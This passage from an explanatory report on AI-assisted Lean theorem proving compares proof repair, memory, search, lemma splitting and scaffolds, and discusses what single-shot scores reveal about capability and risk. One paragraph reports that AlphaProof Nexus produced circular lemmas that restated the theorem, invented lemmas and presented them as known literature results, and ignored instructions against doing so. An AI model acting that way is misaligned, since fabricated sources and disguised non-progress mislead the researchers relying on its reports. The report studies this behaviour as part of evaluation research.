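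On miniF2F, however, the original Goedel and the random mix had exactly the same score, 84.4%. Li and colleagues explain why repair might help on one benchmark and not on another. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p and a repair with probability r. As before, n fresh attempts produce a proof with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the random mix, the expected number of fresh starts is only H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and the other n − H attempts are repairs. The chance of a proof is then about

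1 − (1 − p)ᴴ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᴴ

which is greater exactly when r is greater than p. If n is 64, H is about 4.7. On a problem where p is 0.1% and r is 1%, 64 fresh attempts succeed 6% of the time and the mix succeeds 45% of the time. If p is 10% and r is still 1%, fresh attempts succeed 99.9% of the time and the mix only 67%.

In practice, r varies between failed proofs, since some are nearly right and others are hopeless. But the formula shows that even a repair that will probably fail is worthwhile if a fresh attempt is less likely to succeed.

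The results on miniF2F roughly fit this. On 26 problems of medium difficulty, the repair-trained Goedel solved 20 with fresh attempts and 16 with continual repair. On 38 hard problems, it solved 4 with fresh attempts, 5 with continual repair, 7 with the random mix and 10 with the guided mix. Kimina solved 6 of its 55 hard problems with fresh attempts and 11 with continual repair. The comparison on hard problems is slightly biased towards repair, because "hard" here means that the original prover had failed in 64 fresh attempts.

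### Why the results disagree

Several differences between these experiments could explain why feedback helped in only some of them. Researchers have at least partly tested a few of these differences.

Obsolete syntax explains much of Qwen's result in the first experiment by Li and Li. Fifty of the proofs in its fixed set of failures were in Lean 3 syntax, which Lean 4 rejects, and seeing one made Qwen much more likely to write Lean 3 again. On those 50 problems, it solved 31 with a plain retry, eight after seeing the failed proof and 25 after seeing the proof with its error. On the other 117, it solved 14, 10 and 15, so repair with the error did no worse than a plain retry. But syntax can't explain the results over 64 attempts, where fewer than 1% of the failures in the repair runs were Lean 3 errors. It can't explain DeepSeek-Prover's losses either, because that model's failed proofs were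 all in Lean 4.

Problem difficulty fits more of the evidence. Feedback helped most where fresh attempts almost always failed, as they did for Gemini on most of Lean-IMO-Bench and for Claude on PutnamBench. Qwen's 11 problems were hard, but fresh attempts still succeeded 8.6% of the time on average, which is a high rate for repair to beat. The results from *Compile to Compress* support this explanation directly, though only for provers trained to repair. Difficulty alone isn't a sufficient explanation, since Goedel-Prover-V2 gained nothing from LEAP's loop on the same problems where Gemini gained a lot.

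How a scaffold keeps its history also matters. In the runs of 64 attempts, both models did far better when the prompt left out the failed proofs and kept only the errors. An overlong history can't be the whole cause, because even a single failed proof did harm in the first experiment. AxProverBase also showed Claude its latest failed proof, and Claude still benefited. However, Claude was shown its earlier reasoning as well as its code, and nobody has tested whether this matters. Li and Li also didn't test edited notes like those the full AxProverBase uses.

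Li and Li also ran Qwen with its thinking mode switched off, while Claude had 10,000 tokens of reasoning per proposal in AxProverBase. A model that reasons first can work out what an error means before it writes any Lean. Without that step, the model may find it easiest to copy its failed proof. When Qwen saw its failed proof, the median length of its answers fell from about 3,000 characters to about 2,000. DeepSeek-Prover wrote only about 500 tokens per attempt, which leaves little room for reasoning.

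This explanation is plausible but mostly conjecture. Li and Li had Qwen write a short critique of each failure, then gave it the critique in place of the proof and error. It solved 42 problems, no more than with a plain retry. But a critique of a few sentences is a weak substitute for thousands of tokens of reasoning, and no one has yet run the full comparison with thinking switched on.

Finally, stronger models may be better at repair. Requena and colleagues found that the two Claude models they tested proved about three times as many PutnamBench theorems in the AxProverBase scaffold as the two Gemini models, despite similar scores in single attempts. AxProverBase also had search and memory, so the difference in how well the models used it isn't due to feedback alone.

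The contrast between Gemini and Goedel-Prover-V2 in LEAP supports the same conclusion, but Goedel-Prover-V2 can use compiler errors in its own format. On the PutnamBench leaderboard that Li and colleagues reproduce, it solved 86 problems in its self-correction mode, at a budget of 184. In their own tests, it solved 41 with 256 fresh attempts. Its poor result in LEAP may be due as much to an unfamiliar prompt, or a longer loop than its training prepared it for, as to any general weakness.

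The effects of model strength and thinking are hard to separate because the strong models in these experiments generally reasoned at length and the weak ones didn't. Running Li and Li's prompts on a current frontier model, with thinking on and off, would separate them. Meanwhile, a scaffold can combine fresh starts with repairs, as the best provers in *Compile to Compress* did.

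## What do library search, memory and splitting into lemmas add?

Memory has helped models more than library search, at least once they can see Lean's errors. Splitting theorems into lemmas helped a lot in LEAP. But later in 2026, a simple loop that leaves the splitting to the model matched most of the systems that require it.

### Memory

The scaffold has to choose what to tell the model about its earlier attempts. Requena and colleagues describe three designs:

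- With no memory, the model sees nothing from earlier attempts and starts afresh each time.
- With a window, it sees its last few attempts in full, including its reasoning, its code and Lean's response.
- With notes, it keeps something like a lab notebook. After each failure, it reviews the attempt, adds any new technical lessons and keeps the important old ones.

The first version of AxProverBase with feedback kept only the latest attempt in memory. Requena and colleagues then tried keeping the last five attempts and, separately, keeping notes. Both changes led to clearly more proved theorems. The version with notes proved 7% more theorems than the five-attempt version at a 20% lower total cost, or 10% lower for an equal number of iterations. Its results also varied half as much between runs. These figures are approximate because each version was run only twice on 100 problems.

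With a window of five attempts, the prompt for the ninth attempt no longer includes the third. Notes can keep the lesson from that attempt in one line. They also keep most of the failed proofs out of the prompt, which may help because the models that Li and Li tested often copied the failed proofs they were shown.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar kind of memory in a newer scaffold of the same name, built at Meta. The model edits a Lean file over many turns and sees Lean's response after every edit. When an attempt fails, another model call condenses the conversation into a summary of verified progress, lessons from failures and useful lemma names. The model then continues from the current file with only this summary. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, these summaries raised the number of solved PutnamBench problems from 554 to 598 out of 672.

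The scaffold also has to set how often to summarise. The table shows how many problems two models solved when Moalla and colleagues varied the number of turns between summaries.

| Turns between summaries | Gemini 3 Flash, Putnam problems (100) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, FATE-X (100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39 |
| 10 | 72 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 |

If the scaffold summarises after every turn, the model keeps losing details it still needs. But keeping everything for 200 turns also hurts, mainly because models seem to work less well when the prompt is very long. Cost matters less, since AI companies typically charge about a tenth of the normal price for text that a model has already read.

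Notes can also preserve a bad conclusion. If the model decides a problem is hopeless and the summary repeats this, the model may stop trying. The prompts in h1 therefore tell the model not to give up just because a problem is unsolved, and tell the summariser not to endorse a decision to give up. On six open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, one attempt with these detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. The detailed prompts also explained the tools and set rules against cheating, so the instruction not to give up may account for only part of the difference.

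### Library search

Search tools help a model find theorems in Mathlib. LeanSearch, for example, converts the model's query and Mathlib's theorems into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the theorems closest to the query. AxProverBase performed best when search was added to feedback and notes, but search improved its results less than feedback or notes had.

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) measured how search and feedback interact by giving GPT-5.2 every combination of three tools: compiler feedback, search, and first drafts from a specialised translation model. The model had to translate 400 theorem statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. A translation counted as correct if it compiled and two language models judged that it meant the same as the original.

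On average, feedback raised the success rate by 32.3 percentage points, search by 6.8 and the drafts by 0.9. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, repeated the analysis on 227 statements from the same textbooks and found average gains of 27.2 points for feedback and 8.5 for search. The table shows the results without the drafts.

| Tools | 400 statements | 227 statements |
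|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| Search | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| Compiler feedback | 61.3% | 56.0% |
| Both | 62.0% | 58.2% |

Search helped a lot when the model had no compiler feedback but added little when it did. Averaged over the runs with and without drafts, adding search to feedback gained 1.2 points in the first study and 3.1 in the second, where the confidence interval includes zero. The gain was small because the search tools mostly let the model check whether a name exists in Lean and what its type is, which compiler errors can also reveal. Search did reduce compiler runs by about 30%.

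These results may not carry over to proofs. A translator mainly needs the right names for mathematical objects, and Lean reports an error when a name is wrong. A proof may need a lemma its writer has never heard of, and error messages usually won't mention it. AxProverBase also gained little from search, but its model had to write a complete proof after each round of searching, so it couldn't look something up, test it and search again.

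In h1, the model can search at any point and test fragments of a proof. Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 of the 100 Putnam problems with all the tools, but only 49 without the tools for searching, testing fragments and inspecting definitions. On FATE-X, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 63 to 49 without the same tools. Both models still received Lean's errors after every edit, so the tools helped even with that feedback. Removing any single tool lowered the score by at most four problems, and having just one search tool, or just the tool for testing fragments, recovered most of the loss. Having some way to look things up or check them seems to matter more than which one the models have.

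Search can also distract a model. In *SorryDB*, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 of the unfinished proofs they had collected from real Lean projects on GitHub. With up to 16 rounds of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash filled 27.9% of the gaps without search and 30.3% with it. One task was to show that if a function is continuous from the right and has a limit from the left at every point, its squared norm has the same two properties. Without search, the model read the definition and proved both properties directly, but with search it kept looking for a suitable lemma and ended up using one that doesn't exist. On another task, showing that a function has a finite integral, the version with search succeeded because it found the right lemma in Mathlib.

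A better model can help more than all these tools. In *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-5.2 with feedback, search and drafts translated 57.7% of the 227 statements correctly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached 83% in a single attempt without tools. The textbooks are public, so the newer models may have seen them in training. However, the paper's check of the rejected translations suggests that the true rates are higher.

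### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

The earlier example of a model that gets each step right 95% of the time shows why splitting can help. That model has about a one-in-a-million chance of writing a 270-step proof in one attempt. If the proof is split into 27 lemmas of ten steps each, the model has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of proving any given lemma in one attempt. With up to five tries per lemma, it has a 75% chance of proving all 27, because a mistake in one lemma doesn't affect the others. Five tries at the whole proof would give it only about a five-in-a-million chance of success.

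This calculation assumes that someone has already found 27 true lemmas that together imply the theorem. Finding them can be the hardest part, and LEAP has a procedure for it:

1. LEAP records the theorem as its first goal.
2. It tries to prove the goal directly, by drafting and revising a whole proof as described earlier.
3. If this fails, it plans how to reduce the goal to several lemmas and writes a *sketch* in Lean. The sketch must prove the goal completely from the lemmas, and only the lemmas may contain `sorry`.
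4. Lean checks the sketch. A language model also reviews whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal and likely to lead to a proof.
5. If the sketch passes both checks, LEAP adds the lemmas as new goals, provided that no goal would then depend on itself.
6. LEAP treats each new goal in the same way. It follows one line of attack at a time and backs up when it gets stuck.

A goal can have several competing sketches, and only one has to work. For a sketch to work, all its lemmas need proofs.

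Kung and colleagues give an example from Lean-IMO-Bench. The problem starts with an infinite sequence of integers c₀, c₁, c₂, …, where c₀ is not 0. The task is to show that for some k, the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + cₖxᵏ has fewer than k different real roots. LEAP's sketch defines K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂, takes k to be the larger of 2 and K + 1, and proposes four lemmas:

- If the polynomial doesn't have fewer than k real roots, it has exactly k, and its degree is k.
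- If it has exactly k real roots and degree k, and k is at least 2, then k is at most K.
- The chosen k is at least 2.
- The chosen k is greater than K.

If the theorem were false for this k, the first three lemmas would imply that k is at most K, which contradicts the fourth. Proving the lemmas therefore completes the proof. The second lemma contains most of the mathematics, and LEAP can now work on it separately.

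### Reusing lemmas and rejecting bad splits

LEAP keeps all its goals in one graph, so different sketches can use the same lemma and LEAP proves it only once. It can also propose lemmas that the current sketch doesn't need but later ones might. Kung and colleagues compared this design with a version that organised its goals as a tree, whose branches couldn't share lemmas. The table also includes the earlier result for the part of LEAP that revises whole proofs without splitting them.

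| Version of LEAP, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Basic set (30) | Advanced set (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without splitting | 36.6% | not reported |
| Splitting, no shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| Splitting, shared lemmas | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Splitting seems to account for most of the improvement, but the comparison with the first row isn't quite fair. That row comes from one run with up to 20 revisions, while full LEAP had two longer runs per problem.

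Sharing lemmas added three solved problems in the Basic set and five in the Advanced set. Four of those five were in algebra and number theory. The gain is plausible, but it is only eight problems out of 60, and Kung and colleagues don't report how much the totals vary between runs.

They tested the reviewer on a single problem, A5 from the 2025 Putnam. With the reviewer, LEAP proved A5 within two runs. Without it, LEAP failed in all eight. In one of the failed runs, LEAP had to show that two sets of permutations, here called A and B, have the same size. It split the problem as follows, in simplified form and with different names:

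```lean
theorem goal : Nat.card A = Nat.card B := by
  rw [← card_listA, ← card_listB]
  exact unfolded

lemma unfolded : listA.card = listB.card := by
  rw [card_listA, card_listB]
  exact subgoal

lemma subgoal : Nat.card A = Nat.card B := by
  sorry
```

The theorem `goal` follows from `unfolded`, which restates it with explicit lists of the permutations. `unfolded` follows from `subgoal`, which is the original goal under a new name. (In a real Lean file, the lemmas would come before the theorem.) Every step is logically valid, so Lean accepts the sketches. LEAP's check for circular dependencies also misses the circularity, because LEAP treats `subgoal` as a new lemma. LEAP then repeated the same split until it ran out of budget.

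A program could catch this exact repetition by comparing the two statements, but subtler versions are harder to detect. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes them in failed runs of AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's system for research problems. The system often put the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Instructions not to do this didn't prevent it. The system also invented lemmas and described them as known results from the literature.

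The A5 test is convincing evidence that circular splits can waste a run, but weaker evidence of how much the reviewer helps overall. If each run had a 20% chance of success with or without the reviewer, eight runs in a row would still fail 17% of the time.

### When does the extra machinery pay?

AlphaProof Nexus directly compares a simple system with an elaborate one. The basic agent runs Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop that writes Lean, compiles it and revises it. The full system can also call AlphaProof, a specialised prover, to fill gaps in a proof sketch. It keeps a shared pool of sketches, which a cheaper model ranks so that the system can develop the most promising ones.

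The full system solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, for a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the basic agent on those nine, and it solved them all. Of the six problems for which they report detailed costs, the full system was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two and about half as cost-efficient on the other four. They didn't run the basic agent on the other 344 problems, so it might have solved some that the full system missed.

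The basic agent depended on a strong model, since it solved none of the nine with two smaller Gemini models. AlphaProof on its own also solved none.

Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on the same six problems, again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five of them, its single attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the full AlphaProof Nexus. These costs exclude failed attempts, but including them raises h1's figure only to $138. The remaining problem, 125, was one of the two that had favoured the full system, and all 16 of h1's attempts at it ended when Lean timed out.

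The results on the 2025 Putnam make LEAP's reviewer look less essential. h1 had no lemma reviewer or goal graph, but it proved all twelve problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model LEAP had used, in one run each and at an average cost of about $7. The two teams may have used different Lean versions of the problems, but A5 can evidently be proved without LEAP's reviewer or goal graph. The reviewer may matter mainly because LEAP makes the model split a goal whenever a direct proof fails, whereas the model in h1 can choose when to introduce lemmas.

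*OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. On 100 of them, a more complex agent again failed to improve the success rate, and access to the mathematical literature made no difference either. On the full set of 492, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. That gap may come mostly from the newer model, which suggests that a better model can soon overtake an elaborate system.

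The details of a simple loop still matter. With Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of the 100 Putnam problems and h1 solved 69. The bad imports that hurt Gemini's results in AxProverBase can't occur in h1, because its file already imports all of Mathlib. In h1, Gemini also solved more problems than Claude Opus 4.5 at the same budget, although it did much worse in AxProverBase. Claude's large lead there is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that Claude is generally better at repairing proofs.

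Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with specialised systems on 707 problems. After they allowed repeated runs and sometimes a newer model, they found only two problems that a specialised system had solved and h1 had not. Some of the 707 problems and their solutions were probably in the models' training data, which could make the systems look more alike than they are. The comparison also doesn't cover projects too large for one file, where h1 has no way to coordinate the work.

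Different methods can still complement each other. In SorryDB, the best single method filled 30.3% of the gaps, while all the methods together filled 35.7%. Extra attempts with the same method would also have produced some of that increase. But Lean's automatic tactics, which need no language model, filled 8.4% of the gaps, including some that every language model missed. Since these tactics take little compute, it makes sense to try them first. Combining language models may help less when one is much stronger than the rest, as GPT-6 Astra was on AutoformBench.

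## What does a single-shot score say about a model?

On hard Lean problems, a single-shot score is a poor predictor of what a model can prove with tools. It better reflects what the model has memorized and how often its first answer is right.

### Scores near the floor

Requena and colleagues compared four models on 100 PutnamBench problems. All four scored about 5% without tools, but in AxProverBase the two Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the two Gemini models. The scores without tools would therefore not have helped anyone choose a model for AxProverBase.

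This is a *floor effect*. If a test is so hard that every model scores near zero, the scores can't show which model is better. Each score here rested on about five solved problems. Five successes out of 100 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%, so models whose true success rates differ severalfold can easily get the same score.

A single-shot score can fail to show a large difference between models. Suppose every proof has 100 steps, and model A gets each step right 90% of the time while model B gets it right 95% of the time. With one attempt at each of 100 theorems, A proves 0.003 theorems on average and B proves 0.6, so both will probably score 0 or 1. B succeeds over 200 times as often as A, but an evaluator would need something like a thousand attempts to notice. With a second try at each failed step, A proves about 37 of the 100 theorems and B about 78.

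Scores near zero can also exaggerate the difference between two models. On the AutoformBench tasks with one gap, GPT-5.6 Sol proved twice as many theorems as Gemini 3.7 Flash in single attempts (6 versus 3), but only 10% more with tools (163 versus 148).

Tool-assisted comparisons can also mislead because they depend on the scaffold. The three-to-one ratio was measured in AxProverBase, and another scaffold can reverse the models' order, as h1 did for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5.

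### Does the ability belong to the model or to the whole system?

One view is that the model already has the ability and the scaffold only elicits it. Another is that the score measures the whole system, so it is a mistake to credit the model alone.

Requena and colleagues found some support for the first view. In both the Claude and Gemini families, the stronger model gained more from the same simple loop. Gemini's rise from 26% to 99% in ProofBench's fixed set-up also suggests that the model matters.

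If a scaffold only brings out abilities the model already has, two competent scaffolds should give similar results. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has tested this on software tasks. It reports a model's *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task the model should complete with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured as the time a human expert would need.

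METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two commercial coding scaffolds with METR's own simpler ones. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before each step. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

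The commercial scaffolds may have been at a slight disadvantage, because their designers expected a human to be present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. The bigger limitation is that all four scaffolds let the model act and see the results, so the experiment can't show how much worse a model would do without that feedback loop.

*Terminal-Bench*, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has produced larger differences between scaffolds. Under the default time limit, OpenAI's models score much higher in Codex than in the Terminus-2 scaffold. But *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that most of this gap disappears when the models get more time, because Codex was mainly faster. Small open models also solved more tasks with a bigger budget, but their scores levelled off lower, which again suggests that the model sets a limit.

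The best controlled evidence for the second view comes from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 questions in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was ReAct. In the second, the model alternated between planner, actor and rater roles. In the third, it wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

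The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. Level 2 is harder than Level 1. A fault in Anthropic's service ended many of the Claude runs early, so the last column gives the result when those runs count as failures.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, with faulty runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
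| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus scored 56% on Level 2 in its worst scaffold, ReAct, and 84% in its best, but about a fifth of its Level 2 runs in the two scaffolds other than ReAct didn't finish. The gap is 28 points if Opus would have done as well on the unfinished runs as on the rest, and 14 if it would have failed them all. The true gap is probably in between.

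Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true on Level 1, where Opus did well in every scaffold, but not on Level 2.

These gaps don't come only from the structure of the loop. ReAct had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and no text editor. Opus did better in the two scaffolds with identical tools than in ReAct, by almost the same margin in each, so much of its gap may come from the tools. Starace also switched off reasoning for all the models, which may have made a written plan more valuable than usual. Still, structure clearly mattered in at least one case, since Haiku did much worse on Level 1 when it had to write the whole plan first than in either of the other scaffolds, including the one with the same tools.

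Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which has results for 18 models from four developers, often in more than one scaffold. After allowing for cost and benchmark, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. In some cases, changing the scaffold made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. On most benchmarks, the ranking of the models also changed substantially between scaffolds.

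Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this work is preliminary, and I wouldn't rely much on the claim that scaffolds matter more than models.

Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes their effects hard to separate from the benchmark's. The result also depends on which models and scaffolds are in the data. Adding a few much weaker models, for example, would increase the share of the variation attributed to models. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga, with 33 scaffolds and over 70 model configurations, in which scores shifted between scaffolds but the ranking stayed stable.

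For Lean, the evidence supports part of each view. The model limits what a run can achieve. The smaller Gemini models, for example, failed in the basic agent of AlphaProof Nexus. But a poor scaffold can hide most of what a model can do, as the AxProverBase results with Gemini 3 Flash show.

The first view fits less well when the scaffold supplies something the model lacks. When Numina-Lean-Agent used a hint from GPT-5.2 for a proof by Claude, part of the credit belonged to GPT-5.2. Lean's error messages are a less clear case. They contain facts about the code that the model failed to predict, but the model still has to work out what to do about them. Whether to call the result the model's ability is partly a choice of words. In practice, only users who have Lean can count on that ability.

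### What a single attempt does measure

A single-shot score measures how well a model can plan a proof and how well it remembers Mathlib and Lean's behaviour. The score can therefore fall when Mathlib's maintainers rename lemmas, even though the model hasn't changed.

Single attempts can separate models well if the task is easy enough. When the task was to translate textbook statements into Lean, GPT-5.2 scored 19.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 83%, both far enough above zero to show progress.

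Single attempts also measure reliability, which matters most when nobody can check the answer. If a model is right with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts are right is pᵏ. If p is 90% and k is 4, that chance is 66%, while the chance that at least one attempt is right is 99.99%. Someone who can check the attempts with Lean can rely on the higher figure, but the lower one matters to someone who has to act on each of four unchecked answers.

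*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between a model's best performance and its dependable performance. Its 544 questions are easy for most people. One is to count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly in a single try and got every family right at least once, but they were consistently right on an average of only 85.8% of the families.

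Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly, so models would probably fail less often on ordinary easy questions. Most of the wrong answers also involved pictures, which have little to do with Lean. The percentages therefore don't apply to proofs, but the distinction between a model's best and its dependable performance does. A single-shot score lies between the two and doesn't determine either.

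*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) rewords questions without changing their meaning, then classes each question as reliable if a model answers every version correctly, brittle if it answers only some correctly, and absent if it answers none correctly. One model that scores 50% might always get the same half of the questions right, while another might get each question right half the time. The second model is more useful with a checker, because retrying will eventually solve every question. Without a checker, the first is more useful if the user knows which half to trust.

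Even "absent" describes only how a model performed under the test's conditions. With LEAP, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved most of the Basic problems it had failed in all 128 single attempts.

When Lean can check the attempts, the single-shot success rate p also determines the average cost of finding a proof by resampling, which is the cost of one attempt divided by p. At 10 cents per attempt, a theorem with a 25% chance of success costs an average of 40 cents to prove, and one with a 0.1% chance costs $100, far more than AxProverBase's average cost per problem.

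Tool-assisted scores also need to be reported with the tokens or money spent to get them. AxProverBase and Hilbert solved 54.7% and 55.9% of PutnamBench in single runs, but AxProverBase used about 4 million tokens per problem and Hilbert about 1,880 million. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per correct answer. In the ReAct scaffold on GAIA's Level 1, Starace found that each correct answer cost 44 cents with Claude Sonnet and 24 cents with Claude Opus, although Opus costs more per token.

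### What a failure means for risk and forecasts

A low unaided score is weak evidence that a model can't do something. On AutoformBench, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 224 of the 230 single-gap tasks in one attempt, then proved 157 of those 224 theorems, or 70%, with tools. Its success rate with tools on all 230 tasks was 71%, so knowing that Sol had failed a theorem in one attempt should have lowered an estimate of its chances with tools by less than one percentage point. Success in one attempt was more informative, since Sol also proved all six of those theorems with tools.

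Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and gives the example of a child who fails a test of understanding other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the question. Passing one test doesn't establish a general capacity either. An accepted Lean proof shows that the model could prove that theorem on that occasion, but the model may have remembered the proof from its training data.

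Underestimating a model matters most when the task is dangerous. *Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out what a model can do. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The protocol recommends techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, multiple candidate answers and scaffolds. It warns that tests without them may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. According to the research it cites, these techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

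AISI also recommends considering who might misuse the model. A criminal with little technical skill may only try a single prompt, while a well-funded group can build a scaffold and pay for long runs. An unaided score is therefore relevant to the risk from the criminal, even if it badly underestimates what the group could do with the model.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's token limit affects its score. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and also analysed existing results from two cybersecurity tests. They set token limits at 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones and let the models submit revised answers. Higher limits substantially raised scores on several benchmarks, and newer models usually scored higher than older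 ones when the limit was high. A test with a low limit can therefore miss some of the progress between model generations.

*More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post from AISI, treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the test stops. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

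The token budget also affects forecasts. For the best recent models, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. For comparison, a trend that doubles every eight months would double every five if it were 60% steeper.

Floor effects can also make progress look sudden. In the earlier example of 100-step proofs, improving from 90% to 95% accuracy per step raises the single-shot success rate from 0.003% to 0.6%, which few tests would detect. Improving from 95% to 99% raises it to 37%. A forecaster who saw only those scores might think the model had not improved for years and then be surprised by the jump, although it had been improving all along.

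Not every low score hides a dangerous ability. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. METR's results suggest that once a model has a competent loop, a more elaborate one may add little. Failure with suitable tools and a budget large enough for the model's score to have levelled off is much stronger evidence of a real limit than failure in a single attempt.

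### Will the gains carry over to work without Lean?

Lean is an unusually good checker. It responds quickly, points to the failed step and almost never accepts a wrong proof, so large gains from tool use in Lean may not carry over to tasks without such a checker.

AISI's results fit this. More compute helped most where models could check their own work, as in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model's score levelled off within its usual compute budget.

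McFadyen and colleagues also tested how much it helps to tell a model whether its answer is right. In one condition, the model received only confirmation that the system had saved its answer. In the other, it received a verdict on whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, a partial score. This feedback helped most on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. Outside a test, people who ask questions like the exam's usually don't know the answers and can't give this feedback, so scores that depend on it may overstate how useful the model would be.

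A checker that makes occasional mistakes can be much less useful than Lean. Suppose a model's answers are right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a checker accepts every correct proof and 5% of incorrect ones. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, an accepted proof is correct 69% of the time, but if that chance is 1%, the figure falls to 17%. More attempts don't improve these figures, because the model stops at the first proof the checker accepts. An imperfect checker is therefore least trustworthy on the hardest problems, where repeated attempts checked by Lean are most valuable.

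The same limitation applies in Lean when the model also has to write the theorem's statement, which is probably why coding agents helped much less on that task.

Scaffolds can still help without a formal checker. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports on First Proof, in which mathematicians set ten research problems and experts graded proofs written in ordinary language. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. IMProofBench, a scaffold from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, used the same ChatGPT model but let it consult other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. The scaffold solved six or seven.

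The gain is only about two problems, and some of it may come from the other models. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro also combines several models internally, so it isn't a bare model. The gain might be larger if the baseline were a single unaided answer.

Grading was also slow and expensive. The organisers brought paid experts together for two days, but some proofs were so borderline that the final scores remained uncertain. AxProverBase can run Lean 50 times on one problem, but no scaffold could have a panel like that grade every draft.

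Cybersecurity resembles Lean in that an attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, so a low single-shot score should offer little reassurance. In medical advice, a model can't easily check whether it was right, so the reliability of its first answer matters more.

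## How should a test of proof ability be run and reported?

Readers can misinterpret an accurate proof score if they don't know which system took the test, what tools it had or how much compute it used. Evaluators can prevent most of these misunderstandings by reporting a few more facts and running a few more comparisons.

### Name the whole system

In October 2026, First Proof ran another round of its test of written proofs, with five entrants and ten new research problems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gives each entrant "one shot per question with no additional interaction". Here "one shot" means only that no human intervenes, not that the model makes only one attempt. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) defined the term the same way for the previous round in *First Proof Second Batch*. They allowed 24 hours and unlimited tokens, and treated a single prompt to a model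 as a special case of a scaffold.

| Entrant | What it was | Problems solved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | IMProofBench's scaffold, with five models from three companies | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's model with a single prompt | 7 |
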